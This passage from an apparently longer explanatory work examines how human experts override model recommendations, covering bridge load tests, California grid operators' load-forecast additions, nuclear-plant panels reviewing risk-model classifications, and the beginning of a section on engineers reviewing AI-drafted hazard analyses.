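Five similar bridges tested in 2017 had calculated ratings between 0.24 and 1.12. After testing, four were rated above 1, with the highest at 1.95, and the fifth was rated only 0.30. The Transportation Research Board advises that a test is unlikely to save a bridge whose rating is close to 0, and that the best candidates for testing are those close to 1.

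It also considers testing generally unnecessary when the rating is well above 1. This is a sensible use of money, but it means engineers mostly test bridges whose ratings they think are too low. The Maine results are therefore good evidence that calculated bending ratings for old T-beam bridges are often too low, but much weaker evidence of how often a rating well above 1 is too high, because few people look for that error.

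The disagreement also led to a better calculation. Schanck and Davids developed a computer model that simulates how a bridge behaves after strain stops rising in proportion to load, and checked it against other researchers' high-load tests of beams and bridges. For the ten Maine bridges, it generally gave higher bending ratings than the diagnostic tests had. If it proves accurate for more bridges, engineers could use it to re-rate similar ones without load-testing each one.

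### Proof load tests

A diagnostic test can't show whether a bridge like the one at Hampden would keep its extra strength under a much heavier load. Posting a weight limit normally leaves that unknown too, which creates the problem of selective outcomes, since nobody finds out whether the bridge would have carried the trucks over the posted limit. A proof load test provides the missing evidence by applying the heavier load while the public is kept off the bridge.

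The target load starts at 1.4 times the effect of the rating vehicle, including a 33% allowance for bouncing. For a 36-ton vehicle, that means a test vehicle of about 36 × 1.33 × 1.4 = 67 tons with the same axle arrangement. Engineers add 10% if the bridge has no alternative path for the load when one part fails, and another 10% if it is in poor condition. Both additions together bring the target to about 80 tons. Engineers can subtract a little for a recent in-depth inspection or for light truck traffic.

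The crew applies the load in steps, removing it and increasing it each time, while engineers watch the gauges for strains, deflections or cracks beyond limits set in advance. If the bridge reaches one of these limits before the target load, they stop, and the bridge does not get the rating. These precautions matter because the test itself can damage the bridge. The Transportation Research Board lists three bridges, in Serbia, Switzerland and France, that collapsed during load tests in earlier times. It advises against proof tests where a bridge might fail suddenly, except in special circumstances and with extra sensors.

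Proof tests are most useful when engineers have good reason to expect reserve strength but can't calculate it, for example because the plans are lost or a chemical reaction has damaged the concrete. A pass shows that the bridge could carry the load on the day of the test. Engineers still have to consider future corrosion, heavier trucks, and whether the conditions that helped the bridge carry the load will last. For example, frozen soil may hold the ends of a bridge in place during a winter test, but it will thaw by summer.

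## California's power grid: operators who correct the load forecast

For years, California's grid operators have overridden their software's forecast of electricity demand on ordinary evenings, usually by raising it. They do this before the software selects which generators to run. In 2025 they added about 1,400 megawatts (MW) on an average evening, roughly 3% of the year's highest demand.

Raising an input counts as an override. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the grid in most of the state, records these changes, and its independent market monitor analyses them in detail in the *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026).

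### From a day ahead to five minutes ahead

Supply has to match demand at every moment, but some generators need hours to start. CAISO's software therefore works in steps:

| Step | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Day-ahead market | Matches offers to sell electricity with bids to buy it, for each hour of the next day |
| Residual unit commitment, also a day ahead | Compares the result with CAISO's own forecast and reserves more capacity if the market has bought too little |
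| Hour-ahead process | Schedules imports and exports for the hour |
| 15-minute market | Starts generators that can start quickly and updates the schedules |
| 5-minute market | Tells each generator how much to produce |

The hardest times are when net load (demand minus wind and solar output) climbs steeply. This happens in the morning and again in the evening, when solar output fades while demand stays high. If demand is higher than forecast, or solar output is lower, CAISO may not have enough generators ready.

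Operators can change the load forecast in each of the real-time steps, an adjustment CAISO calls "imbalance conformance". Suppose the software forecasts 30,000 MW for 7 pm, and an operator adds 1,400 MW in the hour-ahead process and the 15-minute market. The software then schedules imports and starts generators to meet 31,400 MW of load. In the 5-minute market the operator adds only 430 MW, so the software turns some generators down to meet 30,430 MW. That leaves about 970 MW of capacity that can respond within minutes if the forecast proves too low.

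### The same correction on ordinary evenings

Operators' additions to the load forecast in the hour-ahead process and the 15-minute market rose sharply from 2017. In 2025, the average addition between 6 and 7 pm was about 400 MW lower than in 2023 and 2024, but morning additions averaged as much as 770 MW, more than in either earlier year. Additions in the 5-minute market barely changed from 2023 to 2025.

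Operators clearly made some of the largest additions in response to events. On 14 and 15 March 2025, they added 2,500 MW or more in the middle of the day, when solar output was unusually low and some generators weren't following their schedules. They made other large additions during a record heat wave in late May. In those cases, the operators may well have known something that the forecast didn't include. That is less likely to explain an addition they make on most evenings, whatever the weather.

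Most of the addition looks like spare capacity, though some of it may correct a forecast that is too low. If the forecast were too low every evening, CAISO could measure the average error and add it automatically. Operators would also need a similar correction in every market, because 7 pm demand is the same in all of them. Later forecasts are usually more accurate, which could explain part of the gap between 1,400 and 430 MW. CAISO's monitor says operators make the addition both to allow for inaccuracies in the model and to create extra capacity that can increase its output quickly.

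Most of the neighbouring operators that trade with CAISO in a shared real-time market make their larger adjustments in the 5-minute step, as one would expect of people correcting errors as they appear. CAISO and the Bonneville Power Administration, in the Pacific Northwest, are the exceptions.

### One number for demand, another for safety

The forecast gives a single expected value, but actual demand will often be higher, and operators want enough capacity for those occasions too. They could agree with the software about expected demand and still want more generators running, just as the engineer and the pump supplier could both put the chance of failure at 4% and disagree about removing the pump. When the people responsible regularly override a model in one direction, they may therefore have an aim that the model doesn't represent.

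The break-even rule for removing the pump also applies to spare capacity. If each spare megawatt costs *h*, whether or not it is needed, and each megawatt of shortage costs *s*, operators should stop adding capacity when the chance of needing the next megawatt falls to *h*/*s*. If a megawatt of shortage costs 40 times as much as a spare megawatt, that chance is 1/40, or 2.5%, so the spare capacity should cover 97.5% of forecast errors.

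| Cost of a shortage, relative to spare capacity | Share of errors to cover |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% |
| 4 times | 75% |
| 10 times | 90% |
| 40 times | 97.5% |

Choosing a percentile means deciding how much worse a shortage is than a surplus. An operator who can change only the forecast has to express that judgement by overstating demand. The software treats the extra megawatts as real demand, and a reviewer can't tell how much of the change was a correction and how much was a safety margin.

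### The costs and the reasons

Overstating demand in the 15-minute market raises prices there above those in the 5-minute market. In 2025, 15-minute prices were only slightly higher at peak times, according to a presentation by Kurlinski (2026) that is also titled *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance*.

Starting generators that turn out to be unnecessary also costs money. If a generator's market income doesn't cover its bid costs for starting up and running at minimum output, it can receive a top-up called bid cost recovery. These payments came to about $137 million in CAISO's area in 2025, and 88% went to gas plants. But generators also receive top-ups when operators haven't changed anything, so the total isn't the cost of overrides. The part linked to residual unit commitment rose 72% that year, to $47.4 million, while operators' average additions to that process fell 43%.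 CAISO's monitor attributes the higher requirements in that process mainly to "virtual supply", which is offers from traders who don't intend to generate the electricity. CAISO has to back these offers with real capacity.

Operators can also bypass the market and order a particular generator to start, keep running or change its output, which is called exceptional dispatch. Energy from these orders equaled 0.41% of demand in 2025, up from 0.34% in 2024. The orders cost about $8.4 million on top of market prices, compared with total wholesale costs of $8.45 billion.

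Model builders can learn different things from exceptional dispatches than from additions to the forecast. Many of the orders to start a generator in 2025 were for voltage support, which depends on having the right generator in the right place. The day-ahead model doesn't directly include some of these local requirements, and a higher demand forecast would be a poor substitute for including them. Other exceptional dispatches involve no disagreement. When operators ordered energy that was too expensive to clear the market, the most common reason was to test generators, many of them new.

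Operators also block some of the software's instructions, for example when a faulty sensor reading leads it to order a generator shutdown. Shutdowns made up about 63% of the start, stop and reconfiguration instructions that operators blocked in CAISO's area in 2025. This could reflect a general preference among operators for keeping capacity available, but faulty data could also explain it.

The monitor accepts that manual action is sometimes necessary for reliability. It objects to the forecast additions because CAISO could instead buy the spare capacity openly, as a product with its own price. Prices could then rise gradually as capacity became scarce, and the software could buy less when the extra safety wasn't worth the cost.

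The operators have reasons that a product based on forecast errors may not capture. According to the monitor, when they decide how much capacity they need for the next day, they consider:

- fire danger and changes in the weather
- whether imports will be available
- the possible loss of generators
- capacity that may be unable to reach customers
- customers who have agreed to reduce demand when asked
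- the regional reliability coordinator's analysis of the next day.

A record of errors in forecasting demand, wind and solar would include few of these directly. A wildfire that cuts a transmission line, for instance, can cause a shortage even if the net load forecast is perfect.

### Turning forecast errors into a requirement

In 2016 CAISO introduced the flexible ramping product, partly to reduce the need for manual additions. It pays for capacity that can quickly raise or lower output if the forecast is wrong. To decide how much to buy, CAISO originally looked at forecast errors in the same hour over the past 180 days.

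A shorter, invented list of 40 evening errors shows how this works. The errors are in MW, sorted from lowest to highest. A positive error means net load was higher than forecast.

- −1,600, −1,300, −1,100, −950, −850, −750, −700, −600, −550, −500
- −450, −400, −350, −300, −250, −200, −150, −100, −50, 0
- 0, 50, 50, 100, 150, 200, 250, 300, 350, 400
- 450, 500, 550, 600, 700, 800, 900, 1,000, 1,500, 2,300

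The errors add up to zero, so the forecast is right on average and needs no correction. To cover 97.5% of the errors, CAISO needs enough capacity for 39 of the 40 evenings. The 39th number is 1,500, so the upward requirement is 1,500 MW, which would leave CAISO 800 MW short on the remaining evening. Covering 90% would take 800 MW (the 36th number), and covering 75% would take 400 MW (the 30th).

High percentiles depend on very few observations. If the second-worst error had been 2,000 MW instead of 1,500, the requirement would have been 500 MW higher. Even with one error from each of 180 days, only four or five are above the 97.5th percentile.

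CAISO now uses a method called mosaic quantile regression, which estimates how the chosen percentile varies with the current forecasts of demand, wind and solar. In principle, it can require more capacity when conditions are harder to predict. In the 15-minute market in 2025, the two methods compared as follows for upward capacity, across all the areas that shared the requirement:

| Method | Average requirement | Errors covered (target 97.5%) |
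|---|---|---|
| Past errors only | 1,907 MW | 97.4% |
| Regression | 1,729 MW | 96.7% |

The regression required 9% less capacity, but that capacity fell short in 3.3% of cases, about a third more often than intended. When the monitor replicated the regression, it found a statistically significant relationship between the forecasts and the errors in only 31% of intervals. Most of the time, then, the forecasts added little information beyond the past errors.

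The regression did worse when CAISO used it to test whether each area had enough flexible capacity of its own before the hour began. It covered only 88% to 92% of errors, against a target of 95%. CAISO had fitted it to errors in forecasts made 45 to 55 minutes ahead, but the test included some forecasts made more than 100 minutes ahead, which was outside the regression's validated range. The monitor could measure the effect, and coverage was worst for the last quarter of the hour, where the forecasts were oldest.

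A percentile also doesn't reflect the size of the worst errors. In 2025, the highest 2.5% of errors in the 15-minute market ranged from about 2,400 MW to over 6,400 MW. A requirement that covered exactly 97.5% of errors would be the same if the largest error were only 3,000 MW, but an operator would have good reason to care about the difference.

The flexible ramping product came close to its statistical target but did not replace the operators' additions, which rose sharply the year after CAISO introduced the product. In 2025, the price of upward capacity in the 15-minute market was above zero in only 0.4% of intervals for areas that had passed the capacity test, so the product rarely changed which generators ran. The monitor thinks the product's time horizon is too short. It covers the next interval, while operators in the afternoon are preparing for an evening several hours away. The monitor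 has recommended a product with a horizon of one to four hours.

### Letting operators choose the percentile

In residual unit commitment, CAISO has made the operators' safety margin more explicit. It uses the regression to calculate an addition to the day-ahead forecast, and staff choose the percentile based on the next day's conditions. They normally use the 50th percentile when uncertainty is moderate, and can choose a higher one for heavy demand or extreme weather. They can also choose a lower one, or add nothing.

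The monitor estimated which percentiles they chose in 2025 from the size of the additions:

| Target percentile | Share of days | Average addition | Errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5th | 4% | 2,732 MW | 98% |
| 75th | 11% | 1,558 MW | 89% |
| 50th, for about 16 hours of the day | 19% | 1,052 MW | 79% |
| 50th, for peak hours only | 13% | 1,538 MW | 81% |
| No addition | 52% | – | – |

The regression's 50th percentile covered about 80% of the errors, when it should have covered half. One reason is that the regression predicts the largest of the four 15-minute errors in each hour. If the errors are −300, −100, 0 and 200 MW, it uses 200 MW. The monitor calculated that a requirement of about −150 MW would have covered half of all the errors in 2025, while the regression's 50th percentile would have averaged about 700 MW. Operators who chose the "50th percentile" therefore got a much more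 cautious requirement than the name suggests, and may not have known it.

CAISO could discover this because it learns the actual net load whatever the operators decide. It can compare any percentile with the forecast errors on every day of the year, including days with no addition. But when operators make an addition, CAISO doesn't see what would have happened without it. A large forecast error doesn't show that customers would have lost power, because operators could have found more capacity later in the day.

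Making the operators' margin explicit seems to have reduced it. After CAISO changed its procedures for setting additions to the load forecast, the capacity it bought through residual unit commitment fell by 47% from 2023 to 2024. Operators' average additions fell from 656 MW in 2024 to 370 MW in 2025.

### Buying reserves a day ahead

On 1 May 2026 CAISO opened its day-ahead market to other areas, starting with those of PacifiCorp, a utility that serves several western states. CAISO's *Monthly Extended Day-Ahead Market (EDAM) Performance Report for May 2026* (2026) describes the launch, which also introduced new products, including imbalance reserve. Imbalance reserve pays generators a day ahead to be available in case the net load forecast is wrong. It covers much of the uncertainty that operators used to cover by raising the residual unit commitment forecast.

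CAISO had planned to set the requirement at the 97.5th percentile. The monitor thought this was too high for most hours and pointed out that CAISO had used that level on only 4% of days. Shortly before the launch, CAISO chose the 90th percentile instead, though it will consider moving to the 97.5th. By the earlier arithmetic, CAISO is now treating a shortage as 10 times as costly as spare capacity, rather than 40 times.

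This is a sensible use of past overrides, because they show how much caution the operators wanted when they had a choice. But the percentile labels alone understate that caution, since the operators' "50th percentile" covered about 80% of errors. The monitor also argued for a lower requirement because operators can still act after the day-ahead market closes. PacifiCorp worried that a lower requirement might leave some areas with too little capacity, because the same requirement determines how much each area must bring to the market. The monitor has recommended setting that capacity obligation separately.

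Early results suggest that the operators now see less need to intervene a day ahead. Hildebrandt (2026) reported in *Department of Market Monitoring report* that operators in CAISO's area added nothing to the residual unit commitment forecast in May and added to it on only two days in June. In July they added an average of 125 MW, compared with 835 MW in July 2025. Imbalance reserves cost about $10.6 million from May through July.

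The new reserve may not fully explain the drop in operators' additions. Slides from the January meeting of CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) show that operators were already making only minimal day-ahead additions between October 2025 and January 2026. Overall caution may not have fallen either. Hildebrandt reported that upward capacity bought through residual unit commitment still averaged about 1,550 MW from May to July, compared with 1,470 MW in the same months of 2025, although the newer figure includes PacifiCorp's small share.

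### A winter almost without additions

The day-ahead products don't directly replace the 1,400 MW that operators add in real time. In late December 2025, CAISO began a pilot to address the root causes of those additions. In its January slides, CAISO called changing the forecast a "ubiquitous practice" in its markets and described the pilot's first results as promising.

Staff presented later results at the April meeting of CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026). The pilot had continued until early March. In January and February 2026, operators' additions in the hour-ahead process averaged 50 MW in peak hours, down from 1,400 MW in the same months of 2025. Operators changed the forecast 1.3% of the time in January and 0.5% in February. Electricity transfers planned in the 15-minute market also matched those in the 5-minute market more closely, as one would expect once operators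 gave the two markets more similar forecasts.

A low override rate could just mean that managers had discouraged overrides, so it matters whether the grid still had enough spare capacity. It seems to have had more than in the previous winter, since the average capacity available to increase output was higher in most 5-minute intervals. Batteries probably helped, because they respond quickly and supplied over 12,000 MW at evening peaks. Some of the operators' additions may therefore have been a habit from years when the grid had fewer batteries.

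The pilot nearly eliminated these large additions for two months without a reserve product that covers a longer time horizon, so much of the addition seems to have been unnecessary, at least in winter. Yet in June 2026, CAISO's monitor still wrote that such a product "appears to be the only viable way" to reduce the need for them, which is hard to reconcile with the pilot's results.

Summer is a harder test than the pilot period, a winter that CAISO described as relatively quiet. In 2025, CAISO's demand peaked in August. When a heat wave arrived in mid-March, after the pilot ended, operators went back to raising the day-ahead forecast. In August 2026, a market participant asked for more analysis of the causes and market effects of the real-time additions. CAISO replied that it was considering the request, according to its *Extended Day-Ahead Market (EDAM) Performance* (2026). That analysis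 would need to separate hot evenings from ordinary ones, because the operators' case for a large margin is strongest when demand is high and neighbouring areas have little electricity to spare.

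## Nuclear plant panels that review a risk model's classifications

At many US nuclear plants, a standing panel of experts checks how a risk model has classified pumps, valves and other equipment. Each classification is in effect a recommendation, because equipment in the lower class may receive less testing and paperwork. The panel can raise a component's class whenever it has a good reason but can lower it only in a few situations, whereas California's grid operators can change a forecast in either direction.

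### The model and the rule

A probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, estimates how often a plant will have a severe accident. Analysts list the events that could start one, estimate how often each will happen, and work out which combinations of equipment failures and human errors would then damage the reactor core. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, with a 1-in-10,000 chance that every backup then fails. That route to an accident contributes 0.05 × 0.0001 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The sum over all routes is the core damage frequency. Analysts also calculate how often an accident would release a large amount of radioactive material at an early stage.

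Most US reactor rules take an older approach, described in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004). The commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, chose a set of accidents that every plant must withstand. Equipment needed to withstand them is "safety-related" and gets special treatment, meaning tests, inspections and records beyond normal industrial practice. Probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) later showed that some of this equipment matters little to safety and that some equipment outside the category matters a good deal, according to the *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005) from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. Engineers usually call the guideline NEI 00-04.

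The South Texas Project, a plant in Texas, tried to act on such results in the 1990s. In 1997 the NRC let it relax quality assurance for its less important safety-related equipment. The plant saved less than it had hoped, because replacement parts still had to meet separate rules on matters such as earthquakes. The NRC granted a wider exemption in 2001, and in 2004 it offered all plants a similar option in a rule called 10 CFR 50.69. Plants that choose it sort equipment into four "risk-informed safety classes", or RISC:

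| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-significant | RISC-1: keeps its special treatment | RISC-2: must perform as well as the risk analysis assumes |
| Low safety significance | RISC-3: lighter treatment | RISC-4: ordinary industrial treatment |

The main savings come from moving safety-related equipment into RISC-3. The plant can't remove this equipment, and must still inspect and test it to show that it would work in an accident. The plant must also classify whole systems, so it can't classify only the components that are expensive to maintain.

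### Two measures of importance

The model classifies each component using two numbers. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the core damage frequency (CDF) that would disappear if the component never failed. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the CDF would rise if the component were certain to fail.

Fussell-Vesely = (CDF − CDF with a perfect component) / CDF

Risk achievement worth = CDF with the component failed / CDF

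A hypothetical plant has a core damage frequency of 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ per year. This would fall to 9.96 × 10⁻⁶ if a particular safety-related pump never failed, and rise to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ if that pump had failed.

Fussell-Vesely = (1.00 × 10⁻⁵ − 9.96 × 10⁻⁶) / 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.004

Risk achievement worth = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ / 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.5

A component becomes a candidate for the higher class if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 or its risk achievement worth exceeds 2. The pump is below both thresholds.

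Risk achievement worth depends on how much harm a failure would do, while Fussell-Vesely importance also depends on how often the component fails. The difference in risk between a perfect pump and a failed one is 5.04 × 10⁻⁶ per year, but the pump contributes only 4 × 10⁻⁸ per year, so the pump's unavailability in the model must be about 0.8%. If the true figure were 1%, the pump's Fussell-Vesely importance would be just over 0.005 and the pump would fail the test. Panel members therefore have good reason to ask where the 0.8% came from.

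A third threshold, a 20-fold increase in core damage frequency, covers identical components that fail together from a shared cause, such as the same maintenance error. In an example from the Nuclear Energy Institute, losing one of three valves multiplies the frequency by at most 1.7, because the other two are enough. If all three failed to open, the frequency would rise 54-fold, so all three become candidates for the higher class.

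Engineers repeat the exercise for fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and periods when the reactor is shut down. If a plant has no PRA for one of these, engineers use a simpler screening method that puts everything needed to cope with the hazard in the higher class. For safety-related equipment with low scores, they also assess defence in depth by assuming that a component and any identical ones don't work, then checking whether enough other equipment remains.

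Many components don't appear in the PRA, so they get their class from the function they support, such as injecting water at high pressure. If one component makes a function safety-significant, everything that supports the function starts in the higher class.

Finally, engineers test what would happen if lighter treatment made all the low-class equipment less reliable at once, typically by multiplying its failure rates by 3 to 5. Multiplying the example pump's failure rates alone by 5 would raise the core damage frequency by only 1.6%. If 50 pumps had the same effect, the frequency would rise by about 80%, even though each pump is below the thresholds.

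### Who sits on the panel and what it asks

The rule gives the final classification to an Integrated Decision-making Panel. Its members must know the plant and, between them, have expertise in PRA, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. The Nuclear Energy Institute recommends at least five members, including someone qualified as a senior reactor operator. It also recommends training them in the limits and assumptions of their plant's PRA.

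For each function, members see the results for every hazard, the sensitivity studies, the defence-in-depth assessment and the reasons for the proposed class. Before confirming a low class for safety-related equipment, they consider seven questions, mostly about matters that the model may leave out:

1. Could a failure directly start a type of accident that the analysts excluded from the PRA as too rare?
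2. Could it cause a leak of reactor coolant too large for the normal supply to replace?
3. Could it disable a basic safety function, even indirectly, for example by damaging something nearby?
4. Do the emergency procedures rely on this equipment as the only way to carry out an action needed in an accident?
5. Do they rely on it as the only way to protect the containment building in the long term, monitor conditions after an accident or support emergency planning outside the plant?
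6. Could a failure stop the plant from shutting down safely or staying shut down?
7. If the equipment helps to contain radioactive material, could its failure force the authorities to protect people outside the plant?

Suppose the system engineer knows that the example pump stands next to electrical cabinets controlling both of the plant's emergency cooling systems. If the pump's seal burst, water would spray over the cabinets and might disable both systems. The PRA includes the pump's failure to start or keep running, but not the spray, so the 1.5 measures only the loss of the pump.

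This is a missing factor, and a colleague can check it by looking. The answer to the third question is yes, so the panel can move the pump from RISC-3 to RISC-1 without waiting for a new calculation. It should also record that the seal is the important part. Otherwise maintenance staff might carefully test whether the pump starts but pay no special attention to the seal.

The panel tries to reach consensus and documents differing opinions, but a simple majority is enough to decide. In a panel of five, three members could therefore confirm the pump's low class over the objections of the operator and the system engineer. This is less cautious than the rest of the method, in which a single unfavourable result usually keeps a component in the higher class. A plant could reasonably require a unanimous vote for the low class, although one stubborn member could then block sensible changes.

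### What the panel may change

The panel's powers depend on how a component got its proposed class:

| Result of the analysis | What the panel may do |
|---|---|
| Low in every assessment | Confirm the low class or raise it |
| High in the PRA for internal events, such as equipment failures at full power | Cannot lower it |
| High in a simpler screening for fire, earthquakes, other hazards or shutdown | Cannot lower it |
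| High in the defence-in-depth assessment | Cannot lower it |
| High only in a PRA for fire, earthquakes, other hazards or shutdown, and low when all hazards are combined | Keep the high class or lower it |
| High only in a sensitivity study of the PRA | Keep the high class or lower it |

The combined figure is an average weighted by each hazard's share of the total risk. If a valve has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.02 for fire and 0.002 for internal events, and fire accounts for 10% of the core damage frequency, the combined figure is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0038. That is below 0.005, so the panel may lower the valve's class if the other evidence supports it. Members can still see from the separate fire result that the valve matters in a fire, which they could not tell from the average alone.

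If a panel thinks the analysis has misrepresented a component, it can ask analysts to evaluate the component again, which may result in a lower class. Engineers can also examine the individual components that support a safety-significant function. If they find, for example, that a valve locked open has no credible way of blocking the flow, they can propose a lower class for it at another panel session.

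These powers come from the Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline. The NRC accepts the institute's process in Regulatory Guide 1.201, subject to any exceptions or clarifications noted there.

### Why the powers are unequal

One reason is that a PRA calculates core damage frequency as a sum over possible accidents, so anyone who notices an accident the analysts left out has a reason to add risk. To lower a component's class, the panel would have to show that a risk already in the sum is smaller than calculated. The panel may well be right, because the analysts may have used a pessimistic failure rate or ignored a backup, but the analysts can correct those errors and recalculate. Sending the component back to them is much like asking for the corrected cement simulation that BP never requested at Macondo.

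Wrongly lowering the pump's class is also more dangerous than wrongly raising it, because the pump may lose protection it needs in an accident. The plant chooses the panel's members and saves money when a class is lowered, so its own judgement is a weak basis for overruling an unfavourable result.

Requiring several assessments to agree before a component is put in the low class makes a dangerous mistake less likely but increases the number of needless precautions. Suppose the risk analysis, the defence-in-depth assessment and the panel each miss 10% of the important components and wrongly flag 10% of the unimportant ones. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of the important components end up in the low class, but 27% of the unimportant ones stay in the high class. In practice the errors are not independent, because panel members see the results of the risk analysis before they decide,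 and the nursing experiment at Ohio State suggests that a prominent wrong prediction can easily sway people. The share of important components that end up in the low class is therefore probably higher than 0.1%.

### Updating the model and the classes

Plants must review their classifications at least once every two refuelling outages, or every three to four years for most US reactors. They look at changes to the plant, its operating experience and new failure data, and update the PRA and the classes where necessary. If a component in a low safety class is found to be capable of stopping a safety-significant function, the plant should review it immediately.

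An updated PRA can change a component's importance even when the component itself hasn't changed. Suppose the plant installs better backup power and its core damage frequency falls from 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The example pump still contributes 4 × 10⁻⁸, but its Fussell-Vesely importance rises from 0.004 to about 0.0067, above the threshold. Treating the pump more strictly because the rest of the plant became safer would be odd, so the Nuclear Energy Institute tells plants to compare absolute importance, the Fussell-Vesely figure multiplied by the core damage frequency. For the pump this is 4 × 10⁻⁸ both before and after, so it can stay in the low class. When an update does suggest a new class, the panel makes the final decision.

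Plants also count failures among RISC-3 equipment. If a group of similar components has more than twice the expected number, engineers investigate, because the earlier test assumed that failure rates would rise no more than 3 to 5 times. This check is much more reliable for large groups. When four failures are expected, random variation would cause a false alarm only about 2% of the time, and engineers would detect a tripled failure rate about 85% of the time. When one failure is expected, false alarms would occur about 8% of the time, and engineers would detect a tripled rate only 58% of the time.

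These counts show whether low-class equipment is becoming less reliable, but not whether the PRA correctly predicts what would happen if that equipment failed in an accident. Severe accidents are too rare to check that directly. At a rate of 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor per year, a fleet of 93 reactors would have one about every 1,100 years. This is a difficult case of selective outcomes, because a plant could wrongly put a pump in the low class and still run safely for its whole life.

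### Making the criteria explicit

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, criticised an early draft of the guideline. In a March 2002 letter, it asked for explicit criteria for the panels. It also wanted the panels to consider harms not covered by the two main risk figures, such as a containment building that fails late in an accident. The committee thought the reasons for multiplying failure rates by five were weak. In 1999, it had called for guidance and training on how to run expert panels.

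The committee's subcommittee on risk assessment returned to these points in February 2004, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability & Probabilistic Risk Assessment Subcommittee Meeting* (2004). Tony Pietrangelo of the Nuclear Energy Institute said the latest draft dealt with the major issues, but committee members still found gaps. William Shack was surprised that the draft never mentioned the plants' emergency operating procedures. George Apostolakis, who chaired the meeting, thought panels should review components outside the PRA differently from those in it.

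The 2005 guideline addressed much of this criticism. Two of its seven questions refer to emergency procedures, and one of those also covers the containment building in the long term. The third question explicitly includes equipment that the PRA may not model. The guideline also bases the failure-rate multiplier on what monitoring could detect, which is a better justification than simply choosing a number.

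The panel still has to use judgement. For example, it should also check that there is a "reasonable balance" between preventing accidents and limiting their effects, which nobody has quantified. Zoulis (2022), in *Expansion and Use of Risk-Informed Process for Evaluations*, reports that NRC reviewers later had similar trouble. They discussed at length how much defence in depth was enough, because the NRC's guide doesn't define a "significant impact" on it.

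### New work for the panels

Those discussions concerned a second use of the panels, which the NRC introduced in January 2021. A plant can ask for an exemption from a requirement, with a quicker review, if complying would make very little difference to safety. *Guidelines for Characterizing the Safety Impact of Issues* (Zoulis and Kichline, 2021) sets the conditions. The issue must add less than 10⁻⁷ per year to the core damage frequency and less than 10⁻⁸ per year to the frequency of large early releases, and the panel must also find little or no impact on safety. The panel's powers are again unequal, because a favourable finding can't make up for a figure above the limits.

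In the first case, a plant wanted to retire a backup system that starts the flow of cooling water if the reactor fails to shut down automatically. The system was unreliable, and the plant could no longer get proper support or spare parts from the supplier. NRC staff estimated the risk at about 10⁻¹⁰ per year, then realised that their simple model left out accidents in which the reactor did shut down but the cooling water did not start flowing. A second calculation gave about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. The NRC approved the exemption in March 2022.

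NRC staff watched the plant's panel discuss the case in October 2021, then asked for another meeting with the plant to make sure its application would include the panel's main points. The discussion therefore seems to have produced information worth keeping, at least when the regulator was watching. Zoulis doesn't report how often panels change a proposed classification. That rate would be useful, but hard to interpret without the reasons for each change, because a panel that never raised a component's class might have an excellent PRA or might be deferring to it.

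### The rule in 2026

The rule is now commonly used. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* counts applications for 73 reactors between 2014 and September 2025. The NRC had approved 67 and was reviewing the other six.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing, and it aims to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. One measure would let plants use PRA results to show that they can make a change without the NRC's prior approval. Neither that article nor Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) lists a change to 10 CFR 50.69 itself. But the proposal would give PRAs more influence over decisions that the NRC doesn't review in advance, which would make checks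 inside the plant more important.

The NRC is narrowing the role of the committee that pressed for explicit criteria. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that a rule the NRC published in November would limit the committee to reviews required by statute and focus it on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The committee would also lose its power to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

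## AI-written safety analyses and the engineers who review them

The panel at a nuclear plant answers seven fixed questions about what the risk model may have left out. Engineers who review a hazard analysis drafted by a language model usually start with the draft instead, and they find its mistakes more easily than its omissions.

A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could cause harm, with their causes, consequences and safeguards. An entry that calls for a safeguard is a recommendation, and an engineer who deletes or rewrites the entry before anyone acts on it is overriding that recommendation. Leaving a hazard out has much the same effect as recommending no action on it.

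### HAZOP and STPA

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through a drawing of the plant one section at a time. They combine guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For "no flow" in a cooling-water line, the team asks what could stop the flow (a seized pump bearing), what would happen next (an overheated reactor) and what would prevent it (a standby pump).

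System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks at how people and machines control a system. Analysts take four steps:

1. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. An action can be missing when needed, harmful when given, badly timed, or the wrong length.
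4. They work out what could cause each one and write constraints to prevent it.

STPA suits accidents in which every component works as designed but the combination is dangerous. Engineers want software to draft the analysis because it is long and repetitive. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model writes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates a blank for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each blank or explain why that combination doesn't apply.

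With three controllers, four actions each and four blanks per action, the table has 48 blanks, and the model can't skip any of them. But if the model left the maintenance contractor out of the control structure, the 16 blanks for the contractor's four actions would never appear, and the table would still look complete.

### Drafts compared with expert analyses

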